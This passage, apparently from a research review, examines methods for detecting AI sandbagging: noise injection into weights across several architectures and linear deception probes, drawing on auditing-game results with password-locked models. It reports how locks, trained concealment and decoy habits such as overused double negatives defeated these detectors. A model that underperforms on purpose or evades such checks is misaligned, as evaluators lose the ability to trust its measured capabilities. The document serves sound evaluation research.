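Tice and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem. Their classifier did worst on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-small, and they attributed the Llama errors to false alarms on a small sample of GSM8K questions. They still argue that the increases are distinctive enough that an evaluator doesn't need an honest model for comparison. That seems too confident for short tests. A useful comparison model would be honest and score about as badly as the suspected model. The evaluator can also rescore the best noisy models on new questions, which removes any advantage they gained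 by chance.

### Smaller effects in the auditing game

Taylor and colleagues tried low-rank noise on the locked models Cedar and Oak after the auditing game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The average ratio was 1.094 on tests where the models underperformed and 1.038 where they performed well, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.018). When they prompted models to sandbag, typical ratios were about 2.

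A significant difference between averages can still be of little use for judging a single model. Taylor and colleagues report spreads of 0.116 and 0.076 around the two averages. If these are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normally distributed, the ratio separates sandbagged tests from honest ones with an AUROC of only about 66%. The average of 1.094 would also fall among the values for honest models in Tice and colleagues' experiments.

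Starting scores explain part of the difference from earlier results. Cedar imitates a much stronger model than locked DeepSeek does, so its scores have less room to rise. But supplying the password multiplied Cedar's and Oak's scores by about 1.5 on average across the five sandbagged tests, and noise produced only about a fifth of that gain. Noise worked best on reasoning and science questions for Cedar, whose scores there reached 1.25 times their starting level, about the same as with the password.

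The unlocked models often improved with noise too. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the method cannot distinguish sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation, in which an honest model does worse than it could because of the prompt or the answer format. They also note that hundreds of reruns take a lot of compute when each test item is a long task that uses software tools.

### Average noise instead of the best noise

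Niyigaba and colleagues used noise injection as a baseline in their November 2026 study of attention heads. They tuned each method on 400 questions from MMLU, a broad exam, and then reported the average of five trials on other questions, which avoids inflating the results by taking the best run. The table shows accuracy after noise injection for models prompted to underperform, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

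| Model | MMLU | WMDP | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56% (+29) | 49% (+19) | 75% (+57) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% (+24) | 25% (+10) | 30% (+24) |
| Mistral 24B | 33% (+9) | 33% (+8) | 45% (+29) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46% (−1) | 42% (−6) | 53% (+6) |

Noise clearly recovered knowledge in Qwen3-32B. The result for Llama on WMDP is much less convincing, since its score rose from 14.5% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. GPT-OSS-20B got worse on two of the three tests. Fine-tuning it on four correct demonstrations raised its MMLU score by about 15 points, so it did have ability left to recover.

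Results also varied greatly between trials. Llama's score on ARC averaged 30% with a standard deviation of 30 points, so a few noise draws must have done far better than the rest. This is consistent with the original method, which needs only one successful draw, but it means an evaluator who tries one or two draws can easily miss a sandbagger.

Noise did badly on the locked models. Two password-locked versions of Mistral averaged about 15.5% under noise, but reached 50% or more when their replies began with a phrase that promised the correct answer. Two other versions, which had also been trained to scramble their internal representations when the password was absent, stayed at about 0% under noise. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found a ratio of 3.12 for a locked Mistral 7B. Some of the gap may exist because one study used the best run and the other used the average, and differences between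 the locks may explain the rest.

Niyigaba and colleagues' own method switches off or retrains selected attention heads, so it cannot be used on a model without them.

### Honest models that improve with noise

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, March 2026) is the most direct challenge to the principle that noise hardly ever helps an honest model. Gan and Isola made 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen 2.5 models and counted how many did at least as well as the original. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, 0% of the copies did so on GSM8K and 8% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must write an equation with a given result. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the shares were 64% and 60%. The noise level was 0.005, in the middle of the range that Tice and colleagues test.

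These counts include copies that only tied with the original. But Gan and Isola found that the share of copies that beat the original by a fixed margin, such as five percentage points, also rose with model size. They describe large pretrained models as surrounded by specialists, so that a random change to the weights often improves one task and harms others. If they are right, false alarms should become more common as models grow.

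Gan and Isola considered whether the models might have been sandbagging and gave three reasons to doubt it. The strongest is that their method also improved the base version of OLMo 3 7B, whose training data and code are public and include no training to underperform. They also found gains in very small models, which seem unlikely to sandbag strategically. Finally, they argued that if a model knew the answers and only sometimes withheld them, a majority vote over several sampled answers should recover the loss, but their method usually did better than voting.

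Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, scores up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model on 200 training questions and keeps the best 50. Unlike a detection sweep, it then tests those copies on new questions and combines their answers by vote. Because the questions are new, lucky selection cannot explain the gains, so an evaluator who rescores the best noisy models on fresh questions could still get a false alarm. The vote makes the headline gains larger than a single noisy model would usually achieve. Gan and Isola report that the best single copy does substantially worse than the group of 50 but still clearly beats the original.

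Much of the gain comes from formatting. On GSM8K, Gan and Isola separated the problems that Qwen 2.5-3B got wrong from those where it found the right number but put it in the wrong place. RandOpt reached 86.7%, with 19.0 points coming from corrected formatting and 12.3 from newly solved problems. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under strict marking, which gives a ratio of about 1.5 for an honest model. With credit for correct but badly formatted answers, the original would have scored at least 75%, and the ratio would have been no higher than about 1.15.

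That helps reconcile the study with the low honest ratios that Tice and colleagues found. Most of their tests asked for a single letter, which leaves little formatting to fix. Their highest honest ratio, 1.14, came from GSM8K, where the model had to write out its reasoning and present a final answer. Evaluators who use noise injection on open-ended tests should mark answers leniently, because a formatting problem may otherwise look like sandbagging.

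### Noise on the output scores

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains but argued that they don't require specialists near the original weights. They first added noise to smaller and smaller parts of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. On Countdown, the unmodified model scored 66.6% and the full method 90.8%. Noise in any single layer block gave much of that gain. Within the first block, noise in any one component gave at least 85% of it.

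Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and added noise to the logits, the scores a language model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before it picks each token. They drew one random number per vocabulary entry and added it to that entry's logit throughout the test. Each set of numbers makes the model slightly more inclined towards some tokens and less towards others. After the same selection and voting, this method matched or beat weight noise on most reasoning tasks. Across 28 combinations of model and task with equal numbers of tries, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22, and each was better in three.

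For strong models, plain random sampling followed by a majority vote did about as well. This weakens Gan and Isola's third argument against sandbagging, which relied on voting doing worse, but it also reduces the need for sandbagging as an explanation. Varied outputs, selection and voting seem to produce most of the gain. Dufour and colleagues show that the gains do not require useful structure near the original weights, though they do not rule out that such structure exists.

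In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić tested 18 language models. They trained one constant vector per layer and added it to the model's activations for every input. Over 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while an ordinary LoRA adapter reached 74.5%. They similarly argue that the models already had the abilities, and that random noise sometimes happens to push a model into a state where it uses them.

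This is plausible because, in one of their measurements, an adapter with random weights also moved different inputs in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to their common direction, where 1 means identical. That common direction was almost unrelated to the useful one, with a similarity of 0.06. So a random weight change seems to act largely as a constant push in an arbitrary direction. Among hundreds of such changes, a few could help, whether the model was sandbagging or only needed a better prompt.

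These findings suggest a control for noise injection that takes little compute. The evaluator can add random biases to the logits, with as many draws as in the weight-noise sweep, and compare the best scores. If the logit biases raise the score just as much, the improvement is not evidence that a mechanism in the weights is holding the model back. If only weight noise raises the score, sandbagging becomes a more plausible explanation. The control requires only output scores, so it suits any architecture that produces them. None of these studies tried it on a locked model, and logit biases may break some locks too.

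## Choosing where and how much noise to add in other architectures

Tice and colleagues chose their maximum noise level of 0.01 by testing transformers. Nearly all of a transformer's weights are entries in large matrices, and most of those entries have similar sizes, so one noise level σ disturbs all parts of the model to a similar degree. Other architectures combine such matrices with parameters that set how fast a memory fades, decide which part of the network runs, or feed a state back into itself. The same σ can ruin one of these parameters and leave another almost unchanged.

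### The same noise on different Mamba weights

Suppose a typical weight in one of Mamba's projection matrices is 0.02. Noise with σ = 0.01 changes it by about half. If the inputs point in random directions, the noise also changes the matrix's output by about half.

The decay responds differently because Mamba stores its logarithm, A_log:

A = −exp(A_log)

Adding 0.01 to A_log multiplies A by exp(0.01), which raises the decay rate by about 1%. If Δ|A| = 0.01, the share of an old entry that survives 100 tokens falls from 36.8% to 36.4%. Cutting that share to 13.5% would require doubling the decay rate, which means adding about 0.7 to A_log. At σ = 0.01, a draw that large is about 70 standard deviations from the mean.

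The bias for the step size Δ behaves much the same way. Mamba computes Δ with a function that is nearly exponential when Δ is small, so adding 0.01 to the bias increases Δ by about 1%.

| Mamba parameter | Assumed size | Change caused by adding 0.01 | Does LoRA noise reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output projections | 0.02 | 50% of the weight | Yes |
| Short convolution | 0.3 | 3% of the weight | No |
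| D (direct path from input to output) | 1 | 1% of the weight | No |
| A_log | Any | 1% of the decay rate | No |
| Step-size bias | Any, if Δ is small | 1% of Δ | No |

The sizes given for the convolution and D are common starting values that change during training, so an evaluator should measure them in the model being tested. A uniform noise sweep up to 0.01 disturbs the projections heavily but barely changes the parameters that set the decay. The noise can still affect the memory indirectly, through x_proj and dt_proj.

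Rounding can erase even a 1% change. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart. Adding 0.005 to an A_log of 2.5 and rounding to bfloat16 gives 2.5 again. More than half of Mamba's A_log entries start above 2. The evaluator should therefore add the noise in 32-bit precision and keep A_log in that format for the run.

### What LoRA noise misses

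Tice and colleagues tested their password-locked models only with LoRA noise, which changes just the linear layers. The same procedure on Mamba would add no noise to A_log, D, the convolution or the step-size bias. If someone had built a lock by training A directly, LoRA noise could disrupt it only through other parts of the layer, so a flat performance curve would be weak evidence that the lock was absent.

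Recurrent designs differ in whether noise on linear layers reaches the decay. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) describes a model that computes its decay with a small low-rank network, so noise on linear layers can reach the decay directly. Some software may store that network's matrices as plain parameters, which a LoRA library would skip. Printing the list of modules that received an adapter shows whether the matrices were included.

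Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give a simpler way to set the size of low-rank noise than converting between two values of σ. They fill two thin matrices U and V with standard Gaussian numbers and add

σ U Vᵀ / √r

to the weight matrix, where r is the rank. Each entry of the result has the same variance as direct noise with standard deviation σ. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates what the low rank costs when a training method averages over many draws. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 8, its formula gives an increase in variance of only about 0.01%. A noise test keeps the best single draw instead of averaging, so this reassuring figure does not remove the need for several seeds.

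Sarkar and colleagues also provide the closest evidence that a recurrent language model tolerates weight noise. They trained RWKV-7 models by scoring many noisy copies and moving the weights towards the copies that scored higher. A 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 13% to 30%. This training could work only if the noisy copies still functioned and some scored better than others. The gain came from many updates, so a single noisy copy would normally improve much less. But the result suggests that noise can also improve recurrent models that aren't sandbagging, as Gan and Isola found for transformers.

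### Which parts of Mamba are fragile

Two studies have disturbed Mamba's components separately, and they seem to disagree about the decay. In *HPD*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to Mamba and Mamba-2 models to imitate analog chips that store weights imprecisely. At noise levels of 0.03 and 0.04, noise in the output projection sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, while the matrix A, the convolution and the other projections were fairly stable. In the 24-layer Mamba 130M, the last blocks were much more sensitive than the rest, and larger models tolerated noise better than small ones.

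One equation in the paper gives the output projection the dimensions of a map to the vocabulary, but the component tests treat it as part of a Mamba layer. An evaluator should therefore test the output projections inside the layers and the final map to the vocabulary as two separate groups.

Feng and colleagues do not state whether their σ is an absolute amount or a fraction of each weight, so it is unclear whether it can be compared with 0.01. A fraction is more likely, because absolute noise of 0.05 would be two and a half times as large as a typical projection weight and should make the output nonsense. Yet they report that perplexity for the smallest Mamba rose only from about 36 to 45. Their tables imply a steeper rise, from below 34 to above 55, but even that is mild for noise larger than the weights.

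They also tried lognormal noise, which normally multiplies each weight by a random factor, and got almost the same results as with Gaussian noise. With their correction method, the smallest Mamba had a perplexity of 35.78 under both kinds of noise at σ = 0.05. Gaussian noise would match lognormal noise this closely if its size were also proportional to the weight. If so, their strongest noise changes a projection weight of 0.02 by about 0.001, a tenth of the maximum that Tice and colleagues used.

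Li disturbed the decay much more in an experiment on quantization, which saves memory by rounding weights to a few allowed values. Li rounded A_log to 4 bits in one layer at a time and compared the layer's state with the unrounded model's. The two states matched at the first token, because there was no earlier state for the decay to act on. The difference then grew over later tokens, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0 in Mamba 130M and 1.3 to 1.7 in Mamba 2.8B. Rounding the output projection left the same layer's state unchanged, because that projection comes after the recurrence.

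The size of the disturbance explains most of the apparent conflict. Li reports a total rounding error in A_log of 71 to 96 for each of five layers of Mamba 130M, measured as the square root of the summed squares. A_log has 1,536 × 16 entries per layer, so the typical error per entry is 0.45 to 0.61.

| Disturbance | Typical change to an A_log entry | Change in decay rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sweep at its maximum, σ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% |
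| Feng and colleagues at σ = 0.05, if proportional | Up to 0.14 | Up to 15% |
| Li, Gaussian noise on Mamba 130M | 0.15 | 16% |
| Li, 4-bit rounding on Mamba 130M | 0.45 to 0.61 | 57% to 84% |

The 4-bit errors are about 50 times as large as the strongest noise in the usual sweep. The two studies also measured different outcomes: Li measured error in the state, and the other study measured perplexity. Li's Gaussian noise was about as large as the strongest noise in the other study, and the error in the state still grew along the text. Perplexity measures only how well the model predicts words, and a layer's state can drift without much effect on those predictions.

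Noise in A_log cannot make Mamba's memory grow without bound, because A stays negative whatever the noise, which keeps every decay factor between 0 and 1. Digital filters that store their feedback weights directly lack this protection. When Li rounded those weights to 10 bits or fewer in four filters, all four became unstable. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* found that switching to lower-precision arithmetic changed Mamba's outputs about as much as it changed those of transformers. An evaluator can therefore raise the noise on A_log to 0.1 or 0.5 without causing unbounded growth, and would need that much noise to learn whether a lock depends on the decay.

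### Looped models and feedback exposure

In a looped model, noise in a weight affects every loop. Li calls a disturbance "feedback-exposed" when it acts on a recurring state with no identity path, such as a residual connection, around it.

Huginn-3.5B has both kinds of weight. Its entry adapter, which has no such path, combines the latent state s_t with the prompt encoding e:

adapter output = W_s s_t + W_e e + b

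Li added random rank-4 noise of the same total size to either the adapter or two matrices in the core (the residual layers that follow the adapter). With 32 loops, the model's top next-token prediction matched the original model's 71.8% of the time with noise in the adapter and 95.8% with noise in the core. The adapter noise is equivalent to a σ of only about 0.0012 when spread over the adapter's 56 million weights.

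The comparison understates how much a uniform sweep would affect the core. The two core matrices are larger than the adapter, so each of their weights received at most about half as much noise, and the other 14 core matrices received none. But rounding the adapter to 4 bits also did more damage than rounding all 16 core matrices, leaving 10.5% agreement compared with 87.9%. The gap was smaller in Recurrent-Llama-1.4B, at 49.1% compared with 74.8%.

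Li used the spectral radius ρ to describe the feedback. To a first approximation, a small error in the most amplified direction grows by a factor of ρ in each loop, so errors grow if ρ exceeds 1. For Huginn, the average was 1.064 with the original adapter and 1.145 with the 4-bit one. Over 32 loops, constant growth at these rates would give

1.064³² ≈ 7 and 1.145³² ≈ 76

Real errors grow much less than the spectral radius implies. In one experiment, Li removed the accumulated error from the state before each loop, and the final error fell by only about half. The spectral radius describes tiny errors near one particular state, and a larger error moves the model away from that state. The normalization layers also limit how large the signals inside the block can become, and the same prompt encoding enters at every loop.

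Rounding error can level off and still ruin a model's performance. In Recurrent-Llama, the distance between the original and rounded runs came within 1% of its final value after four more loops. Li interprets this as the model settling at a different resting point. With coarse 4-bit rounding, that point was far enough away to reduce the model's score on grade-school maths from 50.2% to 0%. Finer rounding moved it less than a third as far, and the model scored 39.5%.

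More loops do not always make a weight error worse, as Li's test of COCONUT shows even with only 15 prompts. COCONUT feeds a GPT-2 model's output back through the whole model and has no separate adapter, so every layer has a residual path around it. After 4-bit rounding, its agreement with the unrounded model was 44.8% on the first pass and 61.5% after eight more passes.

On a model like Huginn, noise in the adapter could destroy the skill before noise in the core was strong enough to disrupt a lock. The curve would then be flat and fall early, whether or not the core contained a lock. To avoid this, the evaluator can leave the adapter free of noise while varying the noise in the core, and test the adapter separately at lower noise levels.

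A quick sensitivity test can miss the damage from adding noise to the adapter, so the evaluator has to run all the loops to see it. When Li applied small random changes to each layer's input, the adapter's output changed less than that of any of the other 16 matrices. Li also found that a trained rank-4 change to the adapter left 13.4% agreement, compared with 71.8% for a random change of the same size. A lock is also a trained change, so it may strongly affect the model while being small compared with the noise needed to disrupt it.

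### Hybrid models and expert routing

No one appears to have published a weight-noise sweep of a hybrid language model. A uniform sweep would mostly disturb the model's large matrices, so a rise in score could come entirely from the attention and MLP layers. Mamba-2 and gated-delta layers usually store their decay as a logarithm too, but with one value per attention-like head instead of 16 per channel. Each draw of noise therefore samples few values, which is a reason to use more seeds for the decay parameters.

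Many hybrids and transformers also use a mixture of experts, which replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and runs the top few. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) points out that the router makes up a negligible share of the weights but fully determines which experts contribute. In Mixtral, each expert is a complete feed-forward network, while the router has a single vector for each expert.

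Small disturbances easily change which experts a model selects. *Variational Routing* (2026) added noise to the token vectors of Granite-MoE-3B, one layer at a time, and found that even tiny amounts sharply changed the selection. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) tested OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which each run eight experts per token. Gaussian weight noise and 4-bit compression changed the set of experts at 40% to 57% of positions, counted over all layers, even though Felicio left the router's weights unchanged.

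Most of those changes mattered little. Felicio reran the damaged models with the original router scores restored to isolate the effect of routing. Changed routing accounted for only 7% to 15% of the changed token predictions at that level of damage. The scores of the last expert chosen and the first one rejected typically differed by only 0.05 to 0.08, so swapping them probably made little difference.

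More drastic swaps greatly degrade performance. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that, in a model with many small experts, choosing experts at random with probabilities set by the router raised perplexity by 310%. Ignoring the router and choosing uniformly raised it by 1,667%.

Adding noise directly to the router could cause such swaps. If a token's vector has 2,048 entries of typical size 1, router noise with σ = 0.01 changes each expert's score by about 0.45, which is six to ten times the typical gap between the last expert chosen and the first one rejected. At σ = 0.001, the change is about as large as the gap. The router therefore needs its own sweep at lower noise levels. If the model's score stays flat in that sweep, the swapped experts may have been interchangeable.

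### Diffusion models

In a diffusion language model, an error at one denoising step can carry over into the next. Xu and Yang (2025), in *DLLMQuant*, found that the error from quantizing LLaDA-8B to 4 bits grew over the steps. One common quantization method reduced the model's accuracy by more than 16%.

Weight noise may accumulate less than the rounding error Xu and Yang studied. They rounded the activations as well as the weights, and traced much of the build-up to rounding inside attention, which weight noise would not cause. A small error can also disappear between steps, because the next step receives the same input unless the noise changed a word or the order in which the model fills the gaps. If a wrong word stays in place, later steps have to fill the remaining gaps around it.

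We found no published test of random weight noise on a diffusion language model. An evaluator should use the same number of denoising steps throughout the noise sweep, then repeat part of the sweep with a different number. If the best noise level changes with the number of steps, a flat curve at one step count is poor evidence about other step counts.

### A calibration recipe

These results suggest a procedure to replace the fixed range of 0.0001 to 0.01. No one appears to have published a test of it on a sandbagging model of any architecture, so its numbers are starting points.

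1. Divide the weights into groups by what they do. For Mamba, these could be the input projections, the output projections, x_proj with dt_proj, the convolution, A_log with the step-size bias, and the map to the vocabulary. A hybrid adds attention and MLP groups. The router and a looped model's entry adapter each need a separate group.
2. Choose a relative noise strength s. For a matrix whose weights have root-mean-square size w, set σ = s × w. For A_log and the step-size bias, set σ = s, because adding s to a logarithm already changes the rate by a fraction of about s.
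3. Find the lower end of the range on an honest model of the same architecture. Double s from about 0.01 until the noise changes roughly 1% of the model's top predictions on a fixed text.
4. Find the upper end by raising s until the honest model has lost most of its lead over random guessing on the test.
5. Sweep each group alone between these limits, with at least five seeds. Then add noise to all groups together, with each at a strength that costs the honest model about the same accuracy.
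6. Repeat the sweeps on a locked model and a benign control. Keep the settings that raise the locked model's score without raising the control's.
7. Fix those settings before testing the suspect model.

Testing eight groups at six strengths with five seeds takes 240 runs per model, about half the original 500. The third step needs no test questions and takes little compute. Felicio compared 802 compressed or noisy copies of 19 transformers with their originals on the same text. For moderate damage, the share of changed predictions grew roughly in proportion to the size of the disturbance. If noise at s = 0.1 changes 4% of predictions, noise at 0.05 should change about 2%. No one has established this proportionality for recurrent models, so an evaluator should check it at two or three strengths.

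An evaluator may not have a matching version of the suspect model that doesn't sandbag. A related open model can serve as a substitute, though its weights may tolerate different amounts of noise. The evaluator can also measure how quickly noise worsens the suspect model's predictions on ordinary text, where sandbagging would usually serve no purpose. This measurement is less reliable for a lock like Cedar's, whose training included ordinary web pages.

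The meaning of a flat curve depends on what happened during calibration.

| Result on the calibration models | Meaning of a flat curve on the suspect |
|---|---|
| The noise changed almost no predictions | The noise was too weak to test anything |
| The honest model got worse and the locked model never improved | The noise damages the skill before the lock, so the result is uninformative |
| The locked model improved when one group received noise | Some evidence against a similar lock, but little against other kinds |
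| Several differently built locks improved and the benign controls did not | The strongest evidence against sandbagging that this method can give |

Even if noise raised the scores of three out of five locked models and no benign controls, a flat curve would lower a 20% initial probability of sandbagging only to about 9%, because the detection rate would be about 60%. The 60% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five models.

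Whether the curve for one group is flat also depends on the test questions. Noise in A_log may have no effect on a 50-token question, even if a lock relies on the decay, because little of the state fades over that length. The evaluator should first confirm that the locked model still responds to its password with several hundred tokens between the start of the prompt and the question, then repeat the A_log sweep at that distance.

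## Linear probes: the procedure and their record on transformers

A linear probe reads the model's activations while the model answers, so it needs only one run of the test, whereas noise injection takes hundreds. However, the evaluator first has to train the probe on labelled examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, and the trained probe may not generalise to sandbagging.

### Training and scoring a probe

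The usual procedure comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The team looking for sandbaggers in the auditing game used a version of it, which Taylor and colleagues describe in detail. The last step below follows Cooney and colleagues.

1. Write two system prompts that differ in one word, such as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "dishonest".
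2. After each prompt, write short factual statements into the model's turn, so that the model processes them as its own words.
3. Save the residual stream at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five. Without the ending, the probe has to rely more on the model's intent to be dishonest than on the false words themselves.
4. Rescale each entry of the activations by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured on the training examples.
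5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from a token's activations whether the prompt was the honest or the dishonest one.
6. Run the capability test, score every token of the model's answer and average the scores.
7. Score ordinary chats in the same way, and set the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it.

If x_t is the rescaled activation at token t and the answer has n tokens, the score S is

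s_t = w · x_t + b

S = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

and the evaluator flags the answer if S exceeds the threshold. Logistic regression chooses w and b so that 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) is near 1 for dishonest examples and near 0 for honest ones. Since w has thousands of entries, a penalty on large weights helps to prevent the fit from exploiting accidents in the training data. A simpler method skips the fitting and takes the difference of means:

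w = (mean dishonest activation) − (mean honest activation)

Suppose activations had only two entries, with a mean of (3, 1) for dishonest examples and (1, 2) for honest ones. The difference between the means is w = (2, −1). With b = 0, an answer whose three tokens have activations (2, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 1) gets token scores of 3, 4 and 1, which average 2.67. The evaluator sets the threshold so that ten of 1,000 ordinary chats score above it. If that threshold is 2.4, the evaluator flags the answer, but if it is 3, the answer passes.

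A probe's direction can have the wrong sign. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a variant that compares a model's activations for the replies "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?" Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose the direction of "Yes" to represent deception based on their experimental results, although one might expect it to be "No". A probe built this way for a new model therefore needs its sign checked on examples with known answers.

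The choice of layer also affects the result. Taylor and colleagues did not have time to compare all layers, so they trained one probe at a middle layer and one at the last layer, in case the opposing team had fine-tuned only the end of the network. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that Boxo, Socha and colleagues had found that deception probes performed near chance in early layers, best in the middle and somewhat worse towards the end.

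### How the threshold can go wrong

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the detection threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of all tokens in the ordinary chats, but the method called for the 99th percentile of the chats' average scores. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of deceptive answers caught on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

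The correction can raise the threshold if short replies score high, even though averages usually vary less than single tokens, which would tend to lower it. Suppose 98 chats have 200 tokens each, all scoring 1, and two chats have 10 tokens each, all scoring 4. The high scores make up about 0.1% of the tokens, so the pooled 99th percentile is 1. But they belong to 2% of the chats, so the 99th percentile of the chat averages is 4. This is only one possible explanation, but it shows why the evaluator has to compute the threshold from the same kind of score that the test uses.

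A probe's results also depend on which ordinary chats serve as the baseline. In the auditing game, the team used a small set of simple conversations, such as a question about the capital of France. Against this baseline, the harmless model Maple looked suspicious at its last layer. The effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later switched to Alpaca, a larger and more varied set of chats.

The evaluator also needs to know that the model is honest in the baseline chats. If it has deceptive activations there too, the threshold rises and sandbagging becomes harder to detect. Chats that resemble the capability test would make the best baseline, but the model is most likely to sandbag in them.

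### Results on prompted and trained lying

Soopal and colleagues cite AUROCs of 96% to 99.9% for the original probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on test sets that included sandbagging. They also cite *Caught in the Act* (2025) by Boxo and colleagues, whose sandbagging probes fell from 94% to 57% on models that never stated their intent in text. A score of 57% is close to guessing, so those probes may have depended heavily on the written plan, which a locked model such as Cedar does not produce.

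Cooney and colleagues tested the procedure on 31 open-weight models answering trivia questions, using 64 prompts to elicit lies and 64 to elicit honest answers. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 84%. At a false-alarm rate near 1%, a probe with that score would catch about 69% of the lies. Probes generally scored higher on more capable models, but the trend was uneven. Among ordinary transformers in the Qwen 3 family, balanced accuracy was 64% at 4 billion parameters, 87% at 14 billion and 74% at 32 billion.

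The same probe failed on models trained to hide something. Its median balanced accuracy fell from 85% for prompted lies on the corresponding base models to 52%, and its AUROC fell from 91% to 75%. An AUROC of 75% means the scores still carried some information, so much of the failure came from a threshold that no longer fitted. A second probe, which Cooney and colleagues trained on the model's yes-or-no reply to the question "Did you lie?", did better, falling only from 81% to 65%.

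All of these trained models are hybrids, since they derive from Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. The hybrid architecture alone does not explain the failure, because the standard probe reached 95% on prompted trivia lies in the original Qwen 3.5 27B. Training alone does not explain it either, because the probe's balanced accuracy fell to 50% when Cooney and colleagues only prompted that original model to conceal its knowledge of the user's gender.

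### Cedar, Oak and double negatives

In the auditing game, the probes correctly flagged Cedar, the model that sandbagged on many tests. Its deception scores were high at both layers on most tests, and higher than those of the known harmless model. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the scores were also higher without the password than with it, even among questions with the same outcome, right or wrong. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, because the probes tended to give Cedar higher deception scores when it played well than when it blundered.

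The team did not act on this evidence. It had written 53 practice conversations and checked whether scores rose when it told a model to sandbag, but was still unsure what the probes measured. It gave Cedar a 25% chance of sandbagging and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment.

The probes failed on Oak, which sandbagged only on capture-the-flag tasks. Its deception scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. The team had already found the problem in the practice checks, where Oak's scores did not rise as it was instructed to sandbag more, so they ignored its scores.

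The opposing team had also trained Oak and the harmless model Baobab to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions. Both habits raised the probes' scores. The team looking for sandbaggers could see which words were responsible, but could not subtract their effect to check whether any sign of sandbagging remained.

Taylor and colleagues then trained probes on sandbagging itself. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two system prompts of equal length, one asking for good work and the other for subtly bad work, and had it answer 1,319 grade-school maths questions. It got 82% right with the first prompt and 61% with the second. They kept the questions it answered correctly only with the first prompt, and trained probes for the other models on the transcripts from those questions. They avoided using the suspect models' own answers because a suspect might already be sandbagging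 in the examples labelled honest.

The sandbagging probes did about as well as the deception probes. They scored Cedar higher than the known harmless model on capture the flag and tic-tac-toe, but not on BIG-Bench Hard, where Cedar was also sandbagging. They also missed Oak.

### How the type of lie changes the result

Both sandbaggers in the auditing game came from the same Llama model, so its results are weak evidence of how probes behave on other models or other kinds of deception. Moustafa and colleagues tested seven kinds of probe on Mistral Small 3.1 24B, using four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of deceptive model answers. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression at two depths. The last column is for a probe trained on half of each set and tested on the other half, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about deception.

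| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same set, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI | 76% | 84% | 100% |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 40% | 56% | 100% |
| The answer to a hazardous-knowledge question | 64% | 31% | 82% |
| Whether it knows how to do a hazardous task | 14% | 13% | 95% |

The information was usually present in the activations, but a probe trained on other types of lie used the wrong direction. An AUROC of 13% is far from the 50% expected by chance. Reversing every score would raise it to 87%, but an evaluator could not know to do this without labelled examples of that type of lie.

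Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents plain fabrications and denials of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A probe that detected only hazardous content could produce the same pattern, because the honest answers in the dangerous-knowledge set are the ones that admit to having that knowledge.

The third set is the closest to sandbagging, because the model gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that it can answer correctly. However, its labels are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the Llama 3.3 70B version of this set, and it disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies. Random labelling errors would pull a good probe's AUROC down towards 50%, but they would not explain a score of 31%.

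Moustafa and colleagues also varied the training lies, using examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. At the deeper layer, fabrications worked best for detecting lies about being human, and omissions worked best for both hazardous-knowledge sets. A mixture of all three was never best. The study used only 1,000 of these examples, which may be too few to show the benefit of variety.

### More data and follow-up questions

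Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled a far larger dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, in which the text itself shows whether the final answer is false. Their probes were still improving when trained on nearly the full set. At least two of their three model families are hybrids, so this result is only partly evidence about transformers.

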